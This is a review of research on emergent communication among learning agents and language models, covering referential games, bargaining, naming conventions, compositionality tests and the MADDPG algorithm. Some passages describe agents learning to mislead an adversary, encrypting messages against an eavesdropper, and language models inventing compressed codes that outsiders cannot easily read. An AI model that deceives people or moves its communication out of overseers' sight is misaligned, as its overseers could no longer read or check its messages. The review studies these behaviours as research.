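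| C: as B, but the agents see the target in different places | 2 | 8 | 85.7% | Mainly colour |
| D: as C, with five equally common colours and shapes | 2 | 5 | 89.9% | Colour only |

In version A, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position, so the code was partly compositional. This structure disappeared in version B, where the listener had only two objects to tell apart. Changing the viewpoint in version C made position useless, so the agents described colour instead. Separate frames of reference had the same effect in OpenAI's experiment.

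The agents in version D could ignore shape because colour alone was usually enough to identify the target. If the other object is chosen at random, it has the same colour as the target about one time in five, and a listener told only the colour then has to guess. A perfect colour code would succeed 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time, almost exactly what the agents achieved. Describing shape as well could have added at most ten percentage points.

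Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that such codes "essentially overfit to the particular game situation" and report that some training runs produced no working code. Their results agree with the theory. A shared reward led to communication in very different versions of the game, while the form of the code depended on what the agents perceived and how hard the game was.

### Talking while bargaining

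*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) examines communication between agents whose interests may differ, unlike those of the speaker and listener in a referential game. Two DeepMind agents divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has private values for the items, from 0 to 10. They take turns until one accepts the other's latest proposal, and both get nothing if they run out of turns. The researchers varied the limit at random between four and ten turns, because with a known limit the agent that moved second to last could make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

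The agents could have either of two communication channels, both, or neither. One showed each agent its partner's proposal, which was binding. The other carried "cheap talk", nonbinding strings of symbols. When the agents had only cheap talk, their proposals still determined the division, but their partners could not see them. Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, and "prosocial" agents earned the sum of both agents' values.

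Selfish agents bargained well when they could see each other's proposals. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, agent A began by asking for more strawberries than there were. Agent B's last proposal was to keep four peppers and one cherry, worth 35 to B, and leave A one pepper, four cherries and the strawberry, worth 37 to A. The total value of 72 was close to the maximum of 77.

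Cheap talk did not help selfish agents, which obtained 75% of the best possible joint reward with it and 77% with no communication. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took everything. Prosocial agents obtained 99% with cheap talk and 95% without communication. In one game between prosocial agents, agent A initially planned to keep a strawberry that it valued at 9. After receiving agent B's symbols, A left the strawberry to B, which valued it at 10, and the joint reward rose from 72 to the maximum of 73.

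To check whether the symbols carried information, Cao and colleagues trained separate networks to guess the agents' private values from the messages. Guesses made without the messages were right 20% of the time. With the selfish agents' messages, guesses were right 21% of the time for A's values and 25% for B's. With the prosocial agents' messages, the figures were 26% and 81%. The prosocial agents had therefore taken on different roles without being assigned them. B revealed its values, and A used them to decide who should get what.

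Cao and colleagues suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Crawford and Sobel's theory allows partly honest talk between agents whose interests differ only a little, and the failure of these selfish agents doesn't rule that out. The agents also had no memory of earlier games and could not punish a liar, and the researchers suspect that repeated play might make cheap talk more reliable. Communication helped even the prosocial agents only modestly, because they did well without it, and with both channels open they obtained only 92%. Cao and colleagues attribute that result to the training, which they think led the agents to rely on the proposals, whose meaning was already fixed.

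In another experiment, one agent played against ten others. A useful code developed in only one setting, among prosocial agents that could not identify their partners. Even there, the partners used the symbols quite differently, so the group had several private codes and no common language.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

Cao and colleagues based their game on an experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, who had trained bots on human negotiations in English. In the summer of 2017, news outlets widely repeated a false story that Facebook had shut down the bots in alarm because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including a television report of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Hindu printed a news agency's version of the story on 1 August, and one of its journalists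 later cited the story as an example of baseless dystopian reporting.

The bots had drifted away from ordinary English. Gizmodo reported that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to shorthand. A bot might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Lewis explained that the team required the bots to write legibly because it wanted them to be able to talk to people. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017) notes that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, not shut the project down. Batra publicly called the coverage irresponsible, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

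The drift is unsurprising given the other experiments. The bots can reach a deal using any code they both understand, and English has an advantage only if the designers reward it or a person has to understand the messages. OpenAI's researchers had also changed their set-up when their agents' codes became hard to interpret, and nobody had treated that as an emergency.

### Naming conventions among language models

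Language models already know human languages, so researchers have instead asked whether groups of them can agree on an arbitrary name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions, but its prompt does not mention the larger group.

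The researchers tested three Llama models and one Claude model, and all four reached a group-wide convention. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached one. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise their points, so a match between two agents is not emergent in the strict sense. Agreement across the whole group is a better candidate for emergence, since no instruction or score referred to it.

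Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents reacted to their past interactions. In a game with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 51% of first moves, which is not statistically different from half. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, the agent chose M with probability 0.85. After playing Q and then M and failing both times, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. By the third interaction, such differences had raised the overall share of M to 56%, and further interactions reinforced the lead.

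The researchers also added agents that always used a rival letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, it was about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions are spontaneous. The models' training data probably includes accounts of such experiments, so the models may be reproducing known results. When asked, most of the models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code keeps only the matching word after a success, which makes further matches more likely.

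*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends this rule as a standard part of the naming game. It also reports that the models treated the game as one with a single partner. If every pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. This is a good answer to the claim that the models were following a memorised strategy. Memorised results also cannot easily explain why the bias differs between models. But the reply doesn't show how much of the agreement came from interaction and how much from preferences that all copies of a model share.

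Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, came closer to separating the two, using twelve small open models. Ten of them formed conventions, six within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In five of these six, according to the records, the agents had matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list, which every agent had seen in the same order.

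When each agent received its own random order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same name, so the copies shared a preference for the name itself. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, which protects their result from order effects. The researchers had also found that agents choosing from the whole alphabet always agreed on A, because each one already preferred it. Easy agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence of negotiation.

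Interaction can still lead a group to settle on a word that its members don't prefer individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how four models responded to every possible recent history and used the results to simulate much larger groups. Given a choice between "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In most cases, the outcome became more predictable as groups grew, until every run ended with the same word. The group size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

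In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) grouped a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. They filled each model's memory with a different meaningless five-letter label, so the group began in complete disagreement. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest model's label won 78% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a group of three similarly sized models from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, with no clear winner.

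The prompt in this experiment mentioned no reward and no goal of agreeing. Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly a model favours the most common label in its memory. A model that exaggerates this majority repeats its own label for longer, and that label gradually fills the other models' memories. The groups agreed because the models tend to repeat what they have read most often, so language models can form a shared convention without any incentive to coordinate.

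## Tests of whether the agents really had a language

OpenAI's and DeepMind's agents did better when they could exchange symbols, so the symbols must have carried useful information. But the symbols may not have worked like words, which have stable meanings and can form new combinations. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at several universities and at Facebook's AI laboratory tested more directly whether they did, mostly by giving trained agents objects, pictures or messages unlike those in their training.

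### Two bots and 64 objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues built a game called Task & Talk for *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). It has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. An answering bot sees one object. A questioning bot cannot see it but is given two of its attributes to report, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. Both bots receive a reward of 1 if the two reported values are right and −10 otherwise.

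The researchers trained the bots on 80% of the objects with a policy-gradient method and tested them on the rest. In all three versions of the game, the bots answered perfectly for the objects they had trained on.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory of the first round | Both values right for new objects | At least one value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
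| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 symbols each, the bots memorised a codebook. For example, when the object is a red filled triangle and the task is to report colour and shape, the answerer mostly ignores the questions and replies with 14 and then 31. The questioner has learned that this pair stands for a red filled triangle, so it reports "red" and "triangle". The pair 40 and 1 stands for the same object. No single symbol means "red", so the bots can't reliably describe an object if they never agreed on a pair for it.

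In the version with three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, the questioner used its first symbol to specify the whole task, for example Y for colour and shape in either order. The answerer then had 144 possible pairs of symbols to identify one of 16 pairs of values, and its second symbol meant nothing without the first. This code was not compositional, although a vocabulary with one symbol for each of the three attributes and 12 values seems well suited to a compositional code.

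A compositional code appeared only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answer symbols to four and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. Suppose the object is a red filled square and the task is shape and colour. The questioner sends Y to ask for the shape, and the answerer replies 2, for square. The questioner then sends X to ask for the colour, and the answerer replies 4, for red. Because these meanings stay the same in both rounds and for every object, the bots can often describe combinations they have never seen.

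These restrictions left the bots almost no alternative. Two replies, each one of four symbols, allow 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of values. The colour-and-shape task uses all 16, so the reply to X cannot also depend on style. The same reply has to work in the colour-and-style task, so it cannot depend on shape either, which leaves only colour. As long as the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task, as it did here, only a compositional code can succeed every time. The researchers had removed the competing codes but had not given the bots a reason to prefer a compositional one.

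The experiment also doesn't show which restriction mattered more, because the last version changed the vocabulary and the memory together. The test was also small. The percentages for both values match 20, 30 and 58 right answers out of 78, the total that 13 new objects with six tasks each would give. Still, the result agrees with Mordatch and Abbeel's earlier finding at OpenAI that a compositional code appeared after they rewarded agents for keeping their vocabulary small.

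### Success with noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, asked whether the symbols in a referential game name what people see in the pictures. They rebuilt the 2016 game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, in which a sender and a receiver see the same two pictures and the sender uses one symbol to tell the receiver which is the target. Each pair of photographs showed two different kinds of object from a list of 463, and the sender had 100 symbols.

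The trained agents succeeded 100% of the time with new photographs. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, each agent had its own photograph of each object, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. This should have forced the agents to communicate about beavers in general. Agents trained on this version scored 83% with photographs and 87% with noise, although only 19 of 100 training runs had succeeded.

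Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar the agents' internal representations of different pictures were. In successful runs of the easier game, the sender's pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's, but only 0.33 with the original image data. The sender represented two similar photographs of avocados very differently, and a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically.

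The agents had probably learned to compare the two inputs. A symbol might mean something like "the brighter one", though the actual properties were harder to interpret. When the researchers made the other noise input the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. That alone is weak evidence, because a sender that gave each input a fixed name, using 100 symbols evenly, would also change its symbol about 99% of the time. But the researchers saw the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols, where two inputs with fixed names would often share the same one.

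Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, that whether an optimal code must be semantically consistent depends on the game. A code is semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than inputs chosen at random. Under mild assumptions, every optimal code has this property if the receiver has to reconstruct the input as closely as possible. An optimal code may lack it if the receiver only has to pick the target from a set of candidates.

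Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the sender has two messages. It could use one message for 1 and 2 and the other for 9 and 10, or it could pair 1 with 9 and 2 with 10. A receiver that has to reconstruct the number does best to guess the middle of each pair, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 with the first pairing and 16 with the second. A receiver that has to choose between the target and one other number succeeds five times in six with either pairing, because the other number shares the target's message one time in three and the receiver then has to guess. The reward in the choosing task therefore gives the agents no reason to group similar inputs together.

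Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise result does not apply directly to DeepMind's 2018 agents, because those agents had to learn to see and communicate at the same time. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that agents in studies like Bouchacourt and Baroni's usually receive their pictures through a fixed vision network that has already learned to recognise objects.

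However, other agents have succeeded without naming what a person would name. In *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, Keresztury and Bruni (2020) used pictures of letters in different arrangements. Their agents picked the right picture about 90% of the time, but a classifier trained on the messages could not recover which letters were in the picture. Keresztury and Bruni also object that Mordatch and Abbeel identified the meanings of their agents' symbols by hand, which is feasible only with a very small vocabulary.

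### Speakers without listeners

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that the common practice of examining messages for what they reveal about the speaker can be misleading. Communication requires both what the paper calls positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening, in which a message changes what another agent does.

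In their experiment, two agents saw a table of payoffs for each of them, exchanged messages that cost nothing, and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random in every round. To measure signalling, the researchers used speaker consistency, which is how much a message m reveals about the speaker's own next action a:

speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) · log[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

The sum runs over all actions and messages, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Random messages scored about 0.001 in the smallest games, while the trained agents scored about 0.2. The agents seemed to be announcing what they would do. The researchers then repeated the training with changes that should have prevented such announcements.

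| Training | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each agent received random messages in place of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Reward did not train the choice of message | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks chose messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scores stayed about the same when nobody could receive the real messages, so influence on a listener cannot be why the agents learned to signal. Lowe and colleagues traced the pattern to the network's design, in which the same inner layers led to both the action and the message. For an agent to choose well, these layers had to separate situations that called for different actions, and the messages reflected that separation as a by-product. Most of the pattern disappeared when separate networks produced the actions and messages.

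The researchers proposed a measure of listening called the causal influence of communication. In each game, a program changes the speaker's message while holding everything else fixed, and records how the listener's action probabilities change. It then applies the formula above to each game separately, using the listener's action instead of the speaker's.

Suppose a speaker truthfully announces which of two actions it will take, choosing each equally often. The listener always responds correctly, which means taking the same action in half the games and the opposite action in the other half. Averaged over all games, the listener takes each action half the time after either message, so a measure based on overall counts would be zero. Within any one game, however, changing the message reverses the listener's action, and the causal influence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the listener ignored the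 messages, the causal influence would be zero.

In the actual experiment, messages had almost no influence. The minimum possible value of the published scores is above zero. For the smallest games it is 1.386, and the average score was 1.408. In the largest games, 99.9% of scores were within 2% of the minimum. The agents had little reason to listen, since each could see both sets of payoffs and predict the other's action from them.

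This does not undermine the main demonstrations of 2017 and 2018. Lowe and colleagues accept success as adequate evidence of communication in a referential game, where agents only send and interpret signals. OpenAI's agents also had to listen, because they could not otherwise know their partners' private goals. The distinction between signalling and listening matters more for DeepMind's bargaining experiment. The test in which networks guessed the agents' private values from their messages measured only signalling, so the evidence of listening is the modest rise in joint reward. Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, based their social influence reward on causal influence.

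### Long words for common things

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same pattern would develop in messages between two networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest. It could send up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, and the listener had to identify the input.

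Unlike people, who tend to use short words for common things, the networks used long messages for everything and the longest ones for the most common inputs. Their messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by frequency. Random typing would have averaged about 21, and the shortest possible code 2.3. Common English words average 3.7 letters.

Chaabouni and colleagues found the cause by examining untrained networks. The speakers had no preference for long messages, but the listeners could tell long messages apart more easily. Training therefore favoured length, and nothing opposed it because speakers were not penalised for using more symbols. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 and frequent inputs got shorter messages. With too high a penalty, the networks failed to develop a working code. OpenAI's researchers had also given their agents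 a small penalty for each utterance, so we should not credit those agents with discovering brevity for themselves.

### New combinations without a compositional code

Kottur and colleagues judged their bots' codes partly by how well they worked for new objects, assuming that compositionality makes this possible. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) measured compositionality and performance on new objects separately. The objects had two to four attributes, each with four to 100 possible values. The speaker described an object, and the listener had to name all its values. The researchers kept 10% of the combinations of values out of training.

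One of their measures of compositionality, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message is reserved for one attribute. For each position, the measure takes the information the symbol gives about the attribute it predicts best, subtracts the information it gives about the attribute it predicts second best, and divides the difference by the total variability of symbols in that position. The score is the average over all positions. It is 1 if one symbol always gives only the colour and another always gives only the shape, and 0 if every symbol gives as much information about colour as about shape.

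In each of 141 settings, the researchers compared runs that differed only in their random seed. Only four settings showed a significant correlation between any of the three measures of compositionality and success on new combinations, about as many as chance could produce. The tests were weak because most settings had only ten runs. Better evidence comes from a setting with 10,000 possible objects, where many runs generalised well. Among codes that worked for more than 98% of new combinations, positional disentanglement, one of the three measures, ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. Agents can therefore describe new combinations with codes that are not compositional by this measure.

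Compositional codes rarely failed on new combinations. Of the codes with a positional score above 0.5, 90% worked for more than 80% of new combinations. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the speaker fixed and trained a new listener, the listener also learned more compositional codes faster, with correlations of up to 0.87 between compositionality and learning speed.

The number of possible objects mattered most for generalisation. Agents often failed on new combinations when there were few objects, but succeeded almost perfectly when there were many. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from experiments as small as the one with 64 objects. In the settings where codes generalised, successful training also required on average at least 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects, so shrinking the vocabulary to the minimum does not always produce a better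 code.

### Do people face the same restrictions?

If agents' codes resemble language only under such restrictions, a sceptic can say that the designers produced the resemblance. One reply is that people have limits too. Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *A commentary on "The now-or-never bottleneck"*, supports Christiansen and Chater's proposal that our fleeting memory is a fundamental constraint on language. *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) cites recent work in which codes became more systematic, like natural languages, when they had to pass through a narrow channel one piece at a time. Effort matters to people as well. In laboratory experiments that Chaabouni and colleagues cite, human speakers also preferred longer words when length took no extra effort.

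These parallels justify giving agents some limits, but not every limit. People forget much of a long conversation, but they don't normally forget a question they answered a moment ago, as Kottur and colleagues' answering bot did. Its designers imposed this memory limit after two less restrictive versions of the game had failed to produce a compositional code.

A better defence is that the research was meant to find the right conditions. Kottur and colleagues asked which conditions lead to a compositional language, so for them the two failures were results. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, hope that such conditions will help explain how human language evolved. In their view, agents develop a code that is good enough for the task, and expecting anything more is "wishful thinking". They call the codes in the picture game "too human",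 because people also avoid unnecessary effort.

This defence works for experiments that vary the conditions, but not for the claim that language emerges from cooperation alone. Lazaridou and Baroni write that nobody had yet established which conditions are necessary, which are sufficient and how they interact. The best-supported condition in their survey is teaching. In experiments with people and in simulations, codes tend to become more compositional as each generation learns them from the one before.

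### Language models on a tight budget

Language models start with English, so researchers can ask what makes them abandon it. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two models had to treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, and the other had the instructions. Each character they sent used up one second of the available time. In some runs, the models could also discuss their messages between rounds without using up any time.

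With a budget of 2,000 seconds per round, the models wrote ordinary English and usually succeeded. With 150 seconds and no discussion, they generally failed. They developed new codes when the budget was tight and they could discuss. In one run, GPT 5.4 wrote "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone at all six faces of the alien, starting on the left. Most rounds on the tight budget still failed. The two weaker models did not develop their own codes.

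Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the codes much as earlier researchers had tested those of small networks. They worked out the rules of each code, then asked one agent to express a meaning it had not expressed before and the other to decode the result. The agents managed this some of the time, so the codes were more than memorised lists. Newcomers who saw the code in use, but not the discussions that defined it, did better the more rounds they saw. The newcomers also asked about symbols they did not understand, but less often about those they could work out from their parts. This agrees with Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that compositional codes are easier for new listeners.

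The experiment is strong evidence that pressure for brevity can produce a compositional code that outsiders cannot easily read. It is weaker evidence about the origin of language, because the models could define their abbreviations in English.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, removed English from the messages and varied the agents' memory. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played a referential game with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. Some agents saw only the last 20 rounds, while others also kept a private notebook. With 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 75% for those without. But the agents without notebooks had more compositional codes. The correlation between how similar two objects were and how similar their messages were averaged 0.38 for these agents, compared with 0.10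 for those with notebooks. This resembles Kottur and colleagues' result with a forgetful bot, though there were only three runs of each kind and the scores varied widely.

With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, both kinds of agent averaged only 54%. If two objects got the same message early on, the agents rarely found an unused message that would have told them apart. Across their experiments, Talebirad and colleagues found that agents usually learned what each whole message stood for, not what its parts meant, and that most senders used six or fewer different messages for the eight objects. The prompt told senders to give different objects different codes and to reuse them consistently, but did not ask them to build the codes from parts.

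## Comparisons of training algorithms

The tests of invented languages mostly changed the game and kept the learning algorithm, but researchers can also do the reverse. If a behaviour appears with only one algorithm, the choice of algorithm explains part of it. In June 2017, Lowe and colleagues at OpenAI and two universities reported such a case, using the flat world that Mordatch and Abbeel had built. Agents trained with a new algorithm learned to direct a partner and mislead a rival, while agents trained with older ones did much worse. Later researchers tuned the competing algorithms more carefully and found that simpler ones often did about as well.

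### A critic that sees everyone's actions

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) extends DDPG, a method for single learners in which a critic estimates the value of actions and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. In MADDPG, each agent has a policy that receives only that agent's observations and a centralised critic that receives the observations and actions of every agent.

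The extra information addresses the main problem of independent learners, whose environment keeps changing as the others learn. Other agents' policies affect the next state only through the actions they produce. Once the critic knows all the actions, a change in the policies no longer changes the rules it has to learn:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

For example, if an agent learns to gather apples independently, its stored experience of going north becomes misleading once a rival has learned to get there first. A centralised critic also receives the rival's actions from those trips, so it can learn that going north brings apples when the rival stays away, which remains true after the rival improves.

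The value of a situation does still change, because it depends on what everyone will do next. MADDPG therefore recalculates its targets with recent policies. Take a stored step in which the agents observed x and took actions a₁ to a_N, agent i received rᵢ, and the agents then observed x′. The target for agent i's critic is:

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

Here a₁′ to a_N′ are the actions that slightly delayed copies of the current policies would choose in the new situation, and Qᵢ′ is a delayed copy of the critic. Training reduces the squared difference between y and the critic's estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N). Agent i's policy μᵢ, with weights θᵢ, then moves along the average of:

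∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

The gradient of μᵢ measures how the weights affect agent i's action, given its own observation oᵢ. The gradient of Qᵢ measures how the critic's estimate would change if agent i alone adjusted its action. For example, if moving further right raises the estimate at a rate of 0.3, and raising one weight moves the agent right at a rate of 2, the product is 0.6, so training increases the weight.

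Because every agent has its own critic, the method works with shared, opposed or mixed rewards. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone, without the critics. Training requires the other agents' policies, but in one task, agents that estimated those policies from observed behaviour succeeded as often as agents given the actual policies.

### Directing a partner and misleading a rival

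In the communication task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark, and a listener sees three landmarks but doesn't know which is the target. Both receive a higher reward the closer the listener gets to the target. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of trials with MADDPG, compared with 32.0% with DDPG and between 13.6% and 24.8% with four other methods. When training failed, the speaker repeated one symbol and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had also gone to the middle when they could not communicate.

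Lowe and colleagues suggest that the older methods failed because a speaker that sends the right symbol still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way. Older policy-gradient methods did learn when the landmarks stayed in fixed, evenly spaced positions, or when the listener only had to work out in a single step what the speaker had seen. The new algorithm's advantage therefore depended on how difficult the task was.

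In the deception task, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target, but an adversary does not. The agents receive more reward when either of them is close to the target and less when the adversary is close to it.

| Agents' algorithm | Adversary's algorithm | Agents reached the target | Adversary reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
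| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

The adversary's success rate was about 20 percentage points lower when the agents had trained with MADDPG, against either kind of adversary. This is better evidence of deception than the figure Lowe and colleagues give. They write that the MADDPG agents deceived the adversary by covering both landmarks around 94% of the time, but the 94.4% in their results is how often the agents reached the target, which they could do without deceiving the adversary.

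The reward function had a term for keeping the adversary away from the target but none for standing at the other landmark. That tactic is therefore emergent in the strict sense, although the set-up left the agents few other ways to mislead the adversary. A task with secret messages had a similar reward. Alice had to send Bob one of two messages, using a random key that only they knew, and both lost reward if an eavesdropper, Eve, reconstructed the message. The agents found a code for this through training. When all three had trained with MADDPG, Bob was right 96.5% of the time and Eve 52.1%, close to chance. With DDPG, the figures were 92.7% and 67.6%.

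The differences were smaller in cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover several landmarks without colliding. With three agents, the average distance to a landmark was 1.767 for MADDPG and 1.858 for DDPG, and MADDPG agents collided a little over half as often. With six agents, the distances were almost identical. The researchers used ten random seeds for the communication, deception and secrecy tasks but only three for the others, including navigation. They used one learning rate for all experiments, which may have suited some algorithms better than others.

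### Does the explanation hold?

Lowe and colleagues support their design with an argument about ordinary policy gradients. Suppose that each of N agents chooses action 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that all of them earn 1 if everyone chooses action 1 and nothing otherwise. The true gradient makes action 1 more likely for every agent. A learner that estimates the gradient from a single round moves in that direction if the round earned a reward, and otherwise makes no update. The probability of a reward is 0.5ᴺ, which is one in four for two agents and one in 1,024 for ten.

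The paper states this result for a different reward, given whenever all the actions match. With that reward, the true gradient at the starting point is zero, because "everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" are equally good and push each agent equally in opposite directions. No step can then be in the right direction, so the stated result is wrong. The proof in the appendix instead uses the reward for choosing action 1, for which the probability is correct.

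The abstract also attributes the problem to a variance that grows with the number of agents. In this example the variance shrinks, as the appendix notes, but the gradient shrinks faster. The ratio of the gradient to its standard deviation is 1/√(2ᴺ − 1), which falls from 0.58 for two agents to 0.03 for ten.

A centralised critic would not solve this problem for an ordinary policy gradient. Even a perfect critic would return 1 when every agent chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. These values are the same as the rewards, so 1,023 rounds in 1,024 would still produce no policy update.

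*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compares a centralised critic with a decentralised one, which uses only its own agent's observations and actions. The paper proves that if both critics have learned the correct values, they give the same policy gradient on average, and the centralised critic's gradient varies at least as much as the decentralised critic's.

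In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses at random, a decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5. A centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so the policy's training has to average out the difference. The centralised critic is easier to train, however, because its input includes the drink, which explains why the same choice earned 3 one time and nothing the next. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off and expect neither kind of critic to be better in every case.

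A centralised critic does not ensure that agents find the best joint plan either. In another of their games, the best pair of choices earns 11, but the pair can lose 30 if only one agent makes its half of that choice. With a partner that chooses at random among three options, the risky choice averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, while a safer one averages 3.7. Agents with either kind of critic settled on the safe choice, which earns 5.

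The proof covers policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. MADDPG instead trains deterministic policies by following the slope of the critic's estimate, so the proof undermines the general explanation more than the algorithm.

### Independent learners catch up

OpenAI published PPO a month after MADDPG, so the 2017 comparison did not include it. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues later compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, tuning each algorithm separately for each environment. They included independent PPO, in which each agent's critic sees only what the agent sees, and MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralised critic. The table gives each algorithm's best average score over five seeds, and higher scores are better. Agents either shared one set of network weights or each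 had their own.

| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, shared weights | −13.10 | −10.68 | −13.56 |
| Communication, separate weights | −15.56 | −14.35 | −12.73 |
| Deception, shared weights | 12.17 | 11.30 | 8.97 |
| Deception, separate weights | 11.17 | 12.04 | 8.81 |
| Warehouse with four robots, shared weights | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.54 |

In the communication task, a listener that goes to the middle of the landmarks scores about −17, and independent PPO usually did better. When the agents had separate policies, as in the original experiment, MADDPG still scored higher than independent PPO, but the difference was within the uncertainty. In the deception task, independent PPO did better than MADDPG whether or not the agents had separate policies. However, that task was easier to learn than the original because the adversary was already trained and no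 longer adapted.

Papoudakis and colleagues gave PPO ten times as much experience as MADDPG because PPO does not reuse old experience from a replay buffer. PPO trained for 800,000 episodes, compared with 25,000 in OpenAI's communication test, so the older methods of 2017 might also have done better with longer training.

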